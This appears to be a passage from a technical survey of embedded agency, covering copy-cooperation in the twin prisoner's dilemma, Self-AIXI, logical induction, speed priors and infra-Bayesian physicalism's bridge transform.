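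Once the agent believes that its environment contains a copy of itself, it can predict what the copy will do in situations neither has faced by working out what it would do. The same reasoning extends to agents that share only part of their code. Meulemans and colleagues mention organisms with common genes, AI systems built from the same base model, and agents that have independently found the same solution to a problem.

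They measure the link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by comparing the weight of the universe $\lambda$ that combines them with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)$$

The approximation is informal and leaves out a constant. In the example, if we count only the bits for the two agents, it gives $1000+1000-1020=980$ bits. The average of $S$ over all universes, weighted by the prior, is the mutual information between policy and environment. It is zero if the prior treats them as independent and positive otherwise.

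Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior the mutual information is always positive. They also prove that $S$ has no upper limit, so for any number of bits, some policy and some environment share more than that. This holds for every universal machine and every way of encoding the machines, with or without an oracle, provided there are at least two possible actions and two possible percepts. The proof gives the policy and the environment a shared, complicated subroutine. Each needs a long program on its own, but the program for the universe that contains both is hardly longer than either.

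The theorem is about the prior, and its proof uses contrived pairs, so it gives no estimate of how strongly a typical agent's choices are linked to its surroundings. The link also need not affect prediction. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a prior with strong links and a prior with none can produce exactly the same mixture, and hence the same forecasts.

Where the forecasts differ, an agent can learn faster with the linked prior. Its total prediction error in a universe is at most the negative logarithm of that universe's weight, so in the example the bound is 1,020 bits with the link and 2,000 without it. The link makes the bound worse in universes whose agents are unusually dissimilar. Averaged over all universes, the linked prior's predictions are never worse, but this average uses the linked prior's own weights. An agent with these beliefs should therefore expect them to serve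 it well, but whether they do depends on how much code the agents in the real universe share.

### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and has conclusive proof that its opponent is a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

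Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that have to find out whether they are copies of each other. Two agents with the same prior play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. The prior gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy and $1-\alpha$ to its policy being an independent draw from the same distribution. Cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy. Otherwise it loses 1, whatever the other player does. The agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

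If $\alpha$ is less than one half, both start by defecting. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy would defect $k$ times in a row against an opponent that does the same. Under the copy hypothesis only one policy has to have done this, and under the other hypothesis two have. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{copy})}{P(\text{independent})}=\frac{\alpha\,m_k}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k^2}=\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

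As $m_k$ falls, a copy becomes more likely, and once it is more likely than not, both agents switch permanently to cooperation. But $m_k$ does not fall to zero, because some policies defect forever. Suppose these policies have a total weight of one in a thousand. The agents will then eventually cooperate if $\alpha$ is one in a hundred, but defect forever if it is one in ten thousand.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That does not seem to follow, because the count of alternatives showed that the probability of a copy depends on the length of the copying instruction, not on how many bits the copy saves. With a 20-bit instruction, $\alpha$ is about one in a million. "Always defect" is also a very simple policy.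 If it takes 10 bits, $m_k$ never drops below about one in a thousand, and the two agents never cooperate. A simplicity prior makes cooperation between unrecognised copies possible, but whether they cooperate depends on the lengths of a few short programs.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would defect even against an opponent proven to be its copy. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and nothing the agent does can affect what the copy does in the same round. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. In the notation used here, a causal agent treats its action as an intervention from outside and does not update its beliefs about the universe on the action it is considering.

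Meulemans and colleagues accept this method for an agent that stands outside the system it is modelling. But they argue that an embedded agent's decision is one more event in the universe, so treating it as an outside intervention is artificial. Doing so discards evidence and makes the agent's predictions less accurate.

The charge of inaccuracy seems too strong. A causal theorist can expect the copy to do whatever she does, and even bet on it, while denying that this gives her a reason to cooperate. She can also cite joint AIXI's idle button, which that agent presses only because pressing it indicates a generous universe. The two sides could share the same linked prior and forecasts. The theorem about mutual information therefore holds whichever theory of choice is right, but it does not show which one is right.

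Soares asked what "would happen" if a deterministic agent's program produced a different output, and the evidential method offers an answer. An agent with this prior is unsure which universe it is in and which policy it is running. To consider an action, it looks only at the universes in which it takes that action, so it never has to suppose that a program does something it does not do. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their choices decided which universe they live in. For this to work, the agent must give every action positive probability, even one it would never choose. A wide enough class of hypotheses ensures this, since it includes a universe whose bits are all random.

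An agent with independent beliefs about itself and its environment can also learn to cooperate, if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its action. It then believes that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues call this hypothesis ad hoc and causally incorrect. It is certainly causally incorrect, since the other player is a separate agent who moves at the same time. But "the percept copies the action" is among the shortest rules an environment could follow, so a simplicity prior may well give it more weight than the true explanation.

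### Beliefs that experience never tests

Once two copies cooperate in every round, whether they continue depends on what each believes would happen if it defected. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ tiny. If it assigns the remaining $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection, it expects defecting to earn 1, so it cooperates. If it assigns the $\varepsilon$ to being the only one to defect, it expects defecting to earn 3, so it defects. Both sets of beliefs give the same predictions for everything the agents observe while they cooperate. The convergence theorem guarantees correct forecasts along the path an agent follows, but not for actions it never takes.

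Meulemans and colleagues call a situation a subjective embedded equilibrium if every agent chooses the best action according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In repeated games with known rewards, their agents come close to such an equilibrium if the truth has positive weight in their priors. If the agents also have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is such an equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

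Like the matching-pennies players who got stuck in a routine, these agents can get stuck because they expect to earn nothing if they leave theirs. A prior that links the agent to its environment adds another reason to stay, because the agent may believe that leaving its routine is itself evidence that it lives in a poor universe.

### Learning to predict one's own choices

The mixture $\rho$ predicts the agent's own actions, but an agent that plans every future step in full, as AIXI does, makes no use of these predictions when it plans. Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI in 2023 to rely on self-prediction instead. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies it might be running. It chooses the action with the highest value of

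$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V(hae)\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$, $\gamma$ is a number below one that sets how much the future counts, and $V(hae)$ is the value of continuing to act as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI thus estimates how well things will go if it takes this action now and afterwards behaves as it expects to. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will eventually follow.

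An agent that looks only one step ahead can in principle come to act as if it looked much further. Each choice improves slightly on what the agent had predicted it would do. The policy mixture learns from these choices and begins to predict the improvements. The agent then improves on a policy that already looks one step ahead, so it in effect looks two steps ahead, and the process repeats. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's in this way.

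One assumption is that the policy mixture gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent itself. Catt et al. did not show that any mixture satisfies this condition. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since constructed mixtures that do, using reflective oracles, and the reflective universal inductor can serve the same purpose.

Another assumption limits how much further the agent's predicted behaviour may fall short of the best plan after an action it would not normally take. For example, an agent might earn a little by staying in a room and much more by opening a door and then walking through it. A full planner considers both steps together, whereas Self-AIXI considers opening the door and then doing whatever it predicts it would do. If its prior leads it to expect that it would shut the door again, opening it looks pointless.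 It never opens the door, so it never learns that it would have walked through.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that every reasonable class of hypotheses would satisfy this assumption. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture for Solomonoff priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, they find a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to follow the best plan, even though its prior includes the truth. The failure affects Self-AIXI and agents that use a single mixture over universes, but not agents whose planning depth keeps growing.

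*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a different repair, in which Self-AIXI picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise picks the one with the highest predicted value. The agent would then open the door sooner or later. Its behaviour provably becomes nearly optimal in the long run, and the proof doesn't need the disputed assumptions. But random actions are risky, since the agent may try something that disables it. Meulemans and colleagues note that a disabled agent can still count as optimal in the limit, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

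None of these agents has a theory of when to rewrite itself. A universe in the mixture may well contain an agent whose program changes over time, and the self-model could learn to predict the change. Choosing to make such a change is harder, because the agent would need some assurance that its new version would pursue the same aims. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an embedded agent could get this assurance.

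## What if the world is too large for the agent to compute?

Agents that consult an oracle can have hypotheses about worlds that contain them, but no computable universe could supply the oracle. An agent built from ordinary hardware might instead consider only the programs it has time to run. But a program for the world that contains the agent must also do all of the agent's computing, so the agent may not have time to run it.

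### The inductor that rules itself out

Soares imagines an inductor whose hypotheses are the programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has limits of this kind. The inductor runs all these programs to make a prediction, which takes more than $t$ steps. The world that contains it must carry out those steps, so that world exceeds the time limit. It is therefore not among the hypotheses, and the inductor assigns its own existence a probability of zero.

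Raising the step limit $t$ doesn't help. With a million programs and a limit of 1,000 steps, the inductor needs up to a billion steps per turn. If we raise the limit to a billion, it can consider a world that contains the old inductor, but the new inductor needs up to $10^{15}$ steps. A cleverer inductor might not run every program in full, but by the diagonal argument, no predictor can learn every sequence that programs slightly slower than itself can produce.

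The inductor might still predict well, since it only needs a program that prints its observations. If its computing doesn't affect its sensors, a faster program that leaves the inductor out may print the same observations. In the Heating Up game, the agent's computing changes what happens to it, and there may be no fast program that prints what it observes. Soares concludes that embedded agents must reason about worlds they cannot compute, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty.

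### Uncertainty about a known computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a fully specified computation will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. You may not know its output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, and thinking won't help. Or you may know that the computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but not have done the calculation. In that case, you can find the answer by thinking, without observing anything new.

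Standard probability theory can't represent the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This is a truth of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the Bayesian must be just as sure that it isn't. Either way, the Bayesian must already know the answer. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

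This problem affects every update an embedded agent makes. If a hypothesis is a universe too large to run, the agent can't finish computing the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Some philosophers have proposed ignoring an implication until someone proves it, but their proposal doesn't specify what probability the agent should use until then.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

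Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day $n$ the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for each mathematical sentence $\phi$. A share in $\phi$ is worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process proves theorems, and $D_n$ is the set it has proved by day $n$. For example, $D_n$ might be the set of all theorems of arithmetic whose proofs have at most $n$ characters.

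A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. An efficient trader must work out each day's strategy in time polynomial in $n$. To value its holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true, we consider every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with $D_n$. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

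$$\Bigl\{\,\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and $\mathbb{W}$ gives its value in one plausible world. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each new share is guaranteed to earn 50 cents profit. The trader's possible loss is finite but the possible gain is unlimited, so these prices fail the test.

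Traders can also profit from sentences that no one will prove. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. A trader who buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents pays $5. Once the proof of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only for proofs would only estimate whether sentences are provable. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets even an unprovable sentence have a positive probability.

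Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. It combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. Such prices might not exist if traders could place any orders they liked, because a sentence can be about its own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, they could gain at any price. To prevent this, the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles solve the same problem with random answers.

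A logical inductor can learn to predict the results of computations long before it could run them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of this fact exists. Running the program on a particular input still proves the claim for that input. If the inductor kept giving these claims too low a probability, a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs. The probability that the inductor assigns on day $n$ to the claim about the $n$th input therefore approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the program takes to run. The probabilities of the three possible outputs also come to sum to 1. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

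A reasoner that can form beliefs about computations it cannot finish doesn't need to assign zero probability to a universe just because that universe is too slow to run, which removes the reason for Soares's cutoff.

### Beliefs about one's own future beliefs

A logical inductor is itself a program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns what its current prices are, and that its price for a sentence today comes to match the price it expects to set on a later day. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying today and selling later, or the reverse. The inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 70 per cent, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 70 per cent.

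An embedded agent could use this trust when deciding whether to think for longer. But the theorem covers only the prices that a program would compute, which are mathematical facts, and not whether the hardware will survive to compute them. A robot could be right to trust the conclusions its program would reach tomorrow and still be wrong about whether an anvil will crush its computer tonight.

These results also hold only in the long run. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it learns. It also has no method for deciding what to think about.

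### What logical induction does not supply

In the limit, a logical inductor does favour simple hypotheses. If the axioms do not refute $\phi$, its limiting price satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\ \ge\ C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$$

where $\kappa(\phi)$ is a version of Kolmogorov complexity and $C$ is a positive constant. The inductor can also predict data. We add symbols $b_1,b_2,\ldots$ to its language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let them stand for observed bits. The probability it gives in the limit to any finite string of these bits is then at least a fixed fraction of the Solomonoff prior $M$'s. The reverse is false, so in this sense the inductor's limiting beliefs are strictly better than $M$.

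*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as universal induction "given enough time to think". But an agent that must predict its next observation today has only today's probabilities, and the theorem does not constrain those.

The theorem also treats the bits as just a list, without assuming that they come from a camera or that the camera and the inductor are in the same universe. A plausible world is an assignment of truth values to sentences, so it need not have any physics. We could write a sentence stating that a physical theory $q$ and an observer program $s$ together produce the bits, and the inductor would assign it a probability. But logical induction does not specify how to weigh $q$ against $s$, or how to divide belief among several copies of the agent. It could be useful to an agent that already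 had a prior over worlds and bridges and needed to estimate what they predict.

Logical inductors also never become certain of a general law that the axioms neither prove nor refute. In the example of the slow program, the inductor learns to expect, in advance, that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2, but its confidence that this will always hold stays below one. No computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit is guaranteed to do better. This seems a minor limitation, since scientists are rarely certain of their laws either.

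### Charging for running time

One could also keep a prior over programs and make slow programs pay for their running time. In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior based on an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program $p$ of length $\ell(p)\le i$ for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 5, for instance, a 2-bit program gets 8 steps and a 5-bit program gets one. Each further phase doubles these times. The prior is

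$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. Programs that need more steps first appear in later phases, which count for less.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program that prints $x$ in $t(p,x)$ steps contributes $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$ to this sum. They propose a variant that counts length only once:

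$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Doubling a program's running time now reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps has the same weight as a 40-bit program that takes $2^{10}$. Under Schmidhuber's version, the shorter program would have about a million times the weight of the longer one. In the variant, all the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total weight of at most $1/t$.

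A program's weight now falls as it runs, so the prior loses the fixed lower bound that made Solomonoff's convergence theorem work. Suppose a program of $k$ bits prints the first $n$ observations in $n^2$ steps. Then $S_{Kt}$ gives them a probability of at least $2^{-k}/n^2$, and the argument for deterministic environments gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-S_{Kt}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\ \le\ k\ln2+2\ln n$$

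For a 30-bit program and a million observations, the limit is about 48, compared with 21 for the Solomonoff prior. The limit keeps growing with the number of observations, but only logarithmically.

Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for environments that involve chance, provided a program can estimate their probabilities in polynomial time. Over $n$ predictions, $S_{Kt}$ loses at most on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ more than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. They could prove a useful bound for Schmidhuber's version only in deterministic environments, and they suspect that this version fails in environments that involve chance. Coin flips are part of a program's length, and Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, so each flip counts as two bits.

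Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but they are slow to compute. Filan and colleagues' algorithms take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Applying the diagonal argument again shows that neither can run in polynomial time on all inputs. These predictors are therefore too slow to belong to the class of worlds they have been proved able to learn.

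A speed prior has no cutoff, though, so it gives the world that contains the predictor some positive weight. This may not be enough for the predictor to learn that world. If a world's total running time doubles with every observation, its weight halves each time. A program that simply lists the observations loses weight at the same rate, so the prior never comes to favour the lawful world over noise. The predictor has a better chance of learning its world when a polynomial-time program can produce the observations. Computing Schmidhuber's prior then also takes only polynomial time, so a world that runs the predictor as well can stay within polynomial time, as long as the predictions don't affect the observations.

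### Is a large universe too expensive?

A simplicity prior can favour a vast universe because simple laws may generate a great deal of space. A speed prior also penalises the computation needed to generate that space, which seems unjustified if the universe's size is no evidence against it.

The penalty that $S_{Kt}$ puts on running time may be smaller than it sounds, because it depends on the logarithm of the running time. A computation that takes one step for each Planck-sized cell in the history of the visible universe gets a penalty of about 820 bits, roughly the number of bits needed to specify one such cell.

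A program could compute only the Solar System and paint the stars on a distant screen, instead of computing the whole universe. The Solar System is about $10^{14}$ times smaller in each direction, which reduces the penalty for running time by about 140 bits. But the program for the painted sky must account for everything that telescopes record, and a single detailed photograph could contain far more than 140 bits. Ordinary astronomy could therefore add enough to the program's length that the prior favors the full universe, despite its longer running time.

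This works only for places that leave a trace in the agent's observations. If a distant galaxy never affects them, a program that leaves it out is faster and predicts just as well. The speed prior counts against the galaxy's existence only because the galaxy would take time to compute. This makes little difference to an agent that wants only to predict its own observations, but if the agent cares about people in distant galaxies, the penalty does seem unfair, and no later observation can correct it.

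Quantum physics could make the penalty for running time much larger. Every known general method for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. If no method avoids this growth, simulating a thousand interacting particles could add about a thousand bits to the penalty, and simulating a whole universe could add more than any observer's data could outweigh. Measuring running time on a quantum computer would avoid this increase, so whether the universe's penalty is too large for the data to outweigh depends partly on which machine defines the prior.

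### An agent inside a larger computation

Lewandowski and colleagues build the agent's computational limit into their model of the world. Their agent, an embedded automaton, is a finite group of cells in a grid that must be able to run any program. The grid has infinitely many possible states. An agent with $m$ two-coloured cells of memory has at most $2^m$, so if its input stays constant, it must start repeating itself within $2^m$ steps. It also can't perform some tasks that the grid can, such as checking whether a string of any length has equally many zeros and ones.

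Lewandowski and colleagues describe two further limits. An agent must have some minimum size, so it can't read or write the finest details of the grid. The grid may also take several steps to carry out one step of the agent, in which case the agent can't keep pace with its world. This second limit resembles Soares's argument about the inductor, but here it comes from how the world runs the agent.

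They then ask how well such an agent can keep adapting. Their measure, interactivity, compares the complexity of its future inputs and outputs with and without knowledge of the past:

$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

where $b_i$ is the agent's input and output at step $i$. Interactivity is high if the agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes it predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and the whole of it, apart from constants.

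The upper limit on interactivity seems to need another assumption. Suppose an agent with a tiny memory hears a long random recording twice. The first playing makes the second predictable, so interactivity is about as high as the recording is long, even if the agent remembers almost none of it. The proof treats the agent as the source of all its behaviour, but the agent's inputs come from the world. The limit is more convincing for an agent that observes only its own actions, as in the paper's experiment. In that experiment, a deep linear network kept its interactivity up, and larger versions did better, but a standard nonlinear network collapsed.

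An agent seeking interactivity should never stop learning, according to a further theorem. This follows largely from how interactivity is estimated in practice, by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. An agent that wanted only accurate predictions could safely stop learning once it had found a small rule that worked.

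Still, the model suggests that a small agent may need a different aim. Solomonoff's theorem is about converging to the truth, but an agent that cannot store a hypothesis about its whole environment may have to keep replacing one approximation with another. Lewandowski and colleagues do not say what prior the agent should put on these approximations, which could include hypotheses that describe only part of a world.

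## Are probabilities enough for beliefs about one's own computation?

A hypothesis that describes only part of a world has to leave the rest open. A single probability distribution can't do this, because it gives a definite probability even to things the agent knows nothing about. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis is a set of distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) applies this theory to naturalized induction. In the resulting theory, an agent can locate itself in a universe without using a bridge hypothesis, but only if it uses sets of distributions to leave some of its beliefs about computations open.

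### Hypotheses with gaps

Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence are 1 with probability 0.6, and nobody understands the odd-numbered bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain every distribution that fits the rule for the even bits, whatever it does with the odd ones. Economists and decision theorists already used such sets, under the name "imprecise probability". Uncertainty without a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty.

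The agent judges a policy by its worst expected loss over the set $\Theta$:

$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)\,L(x)$$

and picks the policy for which this number is lowest. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected loss cannot be higher than the number it calculated.

A Bayesian could instead average over the set, or guess that the odd bits are coin flips. Kosoy objected to this in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, telling Filan that a bad guess about the odd bits can also ruin what the agent learns about the even ones. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses, A and B. A assigns a 1 probability 0.6 at even places, which is correct, and 1/2 at odd places. B assigns it 1/2 at even places and 1/3 at odd places. If a third of the odd bits are 1s, A loses an average of about 0.08 bits of log-probability at each odd place, while B loses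 only about 0.03 at each even place. After a thousand bits of each kind, B is typically ahead by about $2^{53}$ to 1, and the agent is sure of the wrong rule for the even bits.

A Solomonoff prior would avoid this mistake because it includes a hypothesis that is right about both kinds of bit. But an agent smaller than its universe can't assume that any of its hypotheses is completely true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes this as the setting infra-Bayesianism is meant for.

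### Physics and programs together

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory covers two things at once. One is the physical state of the universe, $x$, which may be a whole history. The other is a table, $y$, that lists the output of every program in some finite collection. The set of all conceivable tables is $\Gamma$. Most of these tables are wrong, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which one is right. (If a program never halts, its entry can be anything, since no observation will ever contradict it.)

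A hypothesis is a set $\Theta$ of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is a table of program outputs and $x$ is a physical state. It links physics to computation by specifying which states correspond to which tables. For example, if a computer shows a program's output on its screen, the number on the screen in $x$ agrees with the entry in $y$. Each hypothesis may describe physical states in its own terms, such as fields, atoms or cells. It has no designated place for the agent or its sensors.

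Each distribution may also sum to less than one, like a semimeasure. Kosoy and Appel call these distributions contributions, and require any set that contains a contribution to also contain every smaller one. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss.

### Which programs does a world run?

Kosoy's informal answer is that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different. For example, a world might contain one machine with a lamp, and the machine may or may not compute a certain bit, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. Under one hypothesis about this world, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the bit is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The hypothesis assigns no probability to the bit itself.

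The machine can produce these numbers by computing the bit and displaying it with probability 0.7, and otherwise lighting the lamp two times in three, whatever the bit is. The lamp is then on with probability $0.7+0.2=0.9$ or $0+0.2=0.2$, depending on the bit. The 0.7 is the total variation distance between the lamp's two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

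Kosoy and Appel get the same figure from a general definition, the bridge transform. This transform adds to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha$ of the tables that the physical world leaves possible. The true table must be in $\alpha$. In the lamp world, a table is one bit. If $\alpha$ is $\{1\}$, the physical world determines that the bit is 1, so the program is running. If $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$, the physical world doesn't determine the bit, so the program is not running.

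If the physical world really leaves every table in $\alpha$ open, replacing the true table with another one from $\alpha$ should give something the hypothesis also allows. The definition turns this into a test. A contribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if, for every function $s$ that replaces tables with tables,

$$\Bigl[(y',x)\ \mapsto\ \sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\ \sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\Bigr]\in\Theta$$

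We change each $y$ to $s(y)$, delete the triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must be a contribution that the hypothesis already contained.

We can apply this to the triples in which the lamp is on and the program is not running. If $s$ turns every table into 0, all their probability moves to "the bit is 0 and the lamp is on", where the hypothesis allows at most 0.2. If $s$ turns every table into 1, the limit is 0.9. Both limits apply, so these triples have a total of at most 0.2. By the same reasoning, the triples with the lamp off and the program not running have at most 0.1. The program therefore fails to run with probability at most 0.3. For any single program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel prove that this limit is

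$$1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1)$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions of physical states for each output, and $d_{TV}$ is their total variation distance. If the lamp always shows the bit, the limit is zero and the program is certainly running. If the lamp behaves the same way for both bits, the limit is one.

The transform sets no upper limit on the probability that the program is running. In the lamp world that probability is at least 0.7, but it may be 1, because a coarse description of the lamp can't rule out that the machine contains a warm wire whose temperature depends on the bit.

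### Why one distribution is not enough

Kosoy claims that the construction breaks down for an agent with ordinary probabilities, because "more or less, all programs are always running". The definition makes this easy to check. Suppose the hypothesis is a single distribution $P$ over pairs (with its smaller versions), and let $\theta$ be a complete distribution in its bridge transform. Choose a table $y'$ and let $s$ turn every table into it. The triples whose $\alpha$ contains $y'$ can then have a total of at most $P(y')$. If we add up these limits for all tables, each triple counts once for every table in its $\alpha$:

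$$\sum_{y,\alpha,x}|\alpha|\,\theta(y,\alpha,x)\ \le\ \sum_{y'}P(y')=1$$

But $\theta$ itself sums to one, so no $\alpha$ can contain more than one table. Every program therefore counts as running, even one that nothing physical depends on. Contributions that sum to less than one can still leave a program's output open, which is presumably why Kosoy says "more or less".

So if the agent gives the bit a probability of exactly one half, the machine counts as computing it under the transform, even if the lamp has no connection to the machine. Kosoy's own example is the question of whether the universe is running 2+2. An agent certain of the sum will always answer yes, because it has no other output to compare with.

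Ordinary probabilities also distort how this agent evaluates its actions. To evaluate an action, it keeps only the contributions in which its own program outputs that action. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a single distribution gives the action a probability of 0.01. The remaining contributions sum to at most 0.01, so the expected loss is also at most 0.01, and the action looks excellent only because the agent was unlikely to take it. If the agent instead leaves its program's output open, a complete distribution can remain for each action.

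These arguments apply to Kosoy and Appel's construction but don't rule out all others. Meulemans and colleagues' agents assign ordinary probabilities to their own actions and avoid the second problem by conditioning, which rescales the remaining probabilities. However, they need a shared oracle and have no test for which programs a universe runs.

Such a test may also not find anything objective. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the bridge transform always treats that fact as one the physical world has settled, so which computations a universe runs seems to depend on what the agent already knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the physical world contains a record of it. They would like a theorem that physicalist agents must agree about which computations are running, but they don't have one.

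### Finding oneself as a running program

The agent knows its own source code, a program $G$ that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers the output of $G$ on a history whose latest observation is "red room". It imagines that this output is to raise the left hand, and then that it is to raise the right hand instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe is running $G$ on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room.

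This replaces the bridge hypothesis. One definition covers every program in every universe, so there is no separate rule about which voltages are the agent's observations. But the definition depends only on outputs, so it is open to Oesterheld's objection that such tests can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same result.

Kosoy and Appel think the bridge distorts a simplicity prior. For AIXI, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event, so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is only slightly longer than one on which they stay the same. AIXI therefore has to take the first hypothesis seriously when someone throws a towel over the camera. In a description of the universe as fields or atoms, the camera is a complicated object with no special role, so a law that mentioned it would need many extra bits.

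A defender of AIXI can answer that this adds little error. By the convergence theorem, a thousand-bit bridge adds at most about 700 to the total error over the whole future in a deterministic environment. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners may do much worse. An agent that has to guess an $n$-bit password may need on the order of $2^n$ attempts, even though the password adds only $n$ bits to the hypothesis. A single rare mistake can also do great harm.

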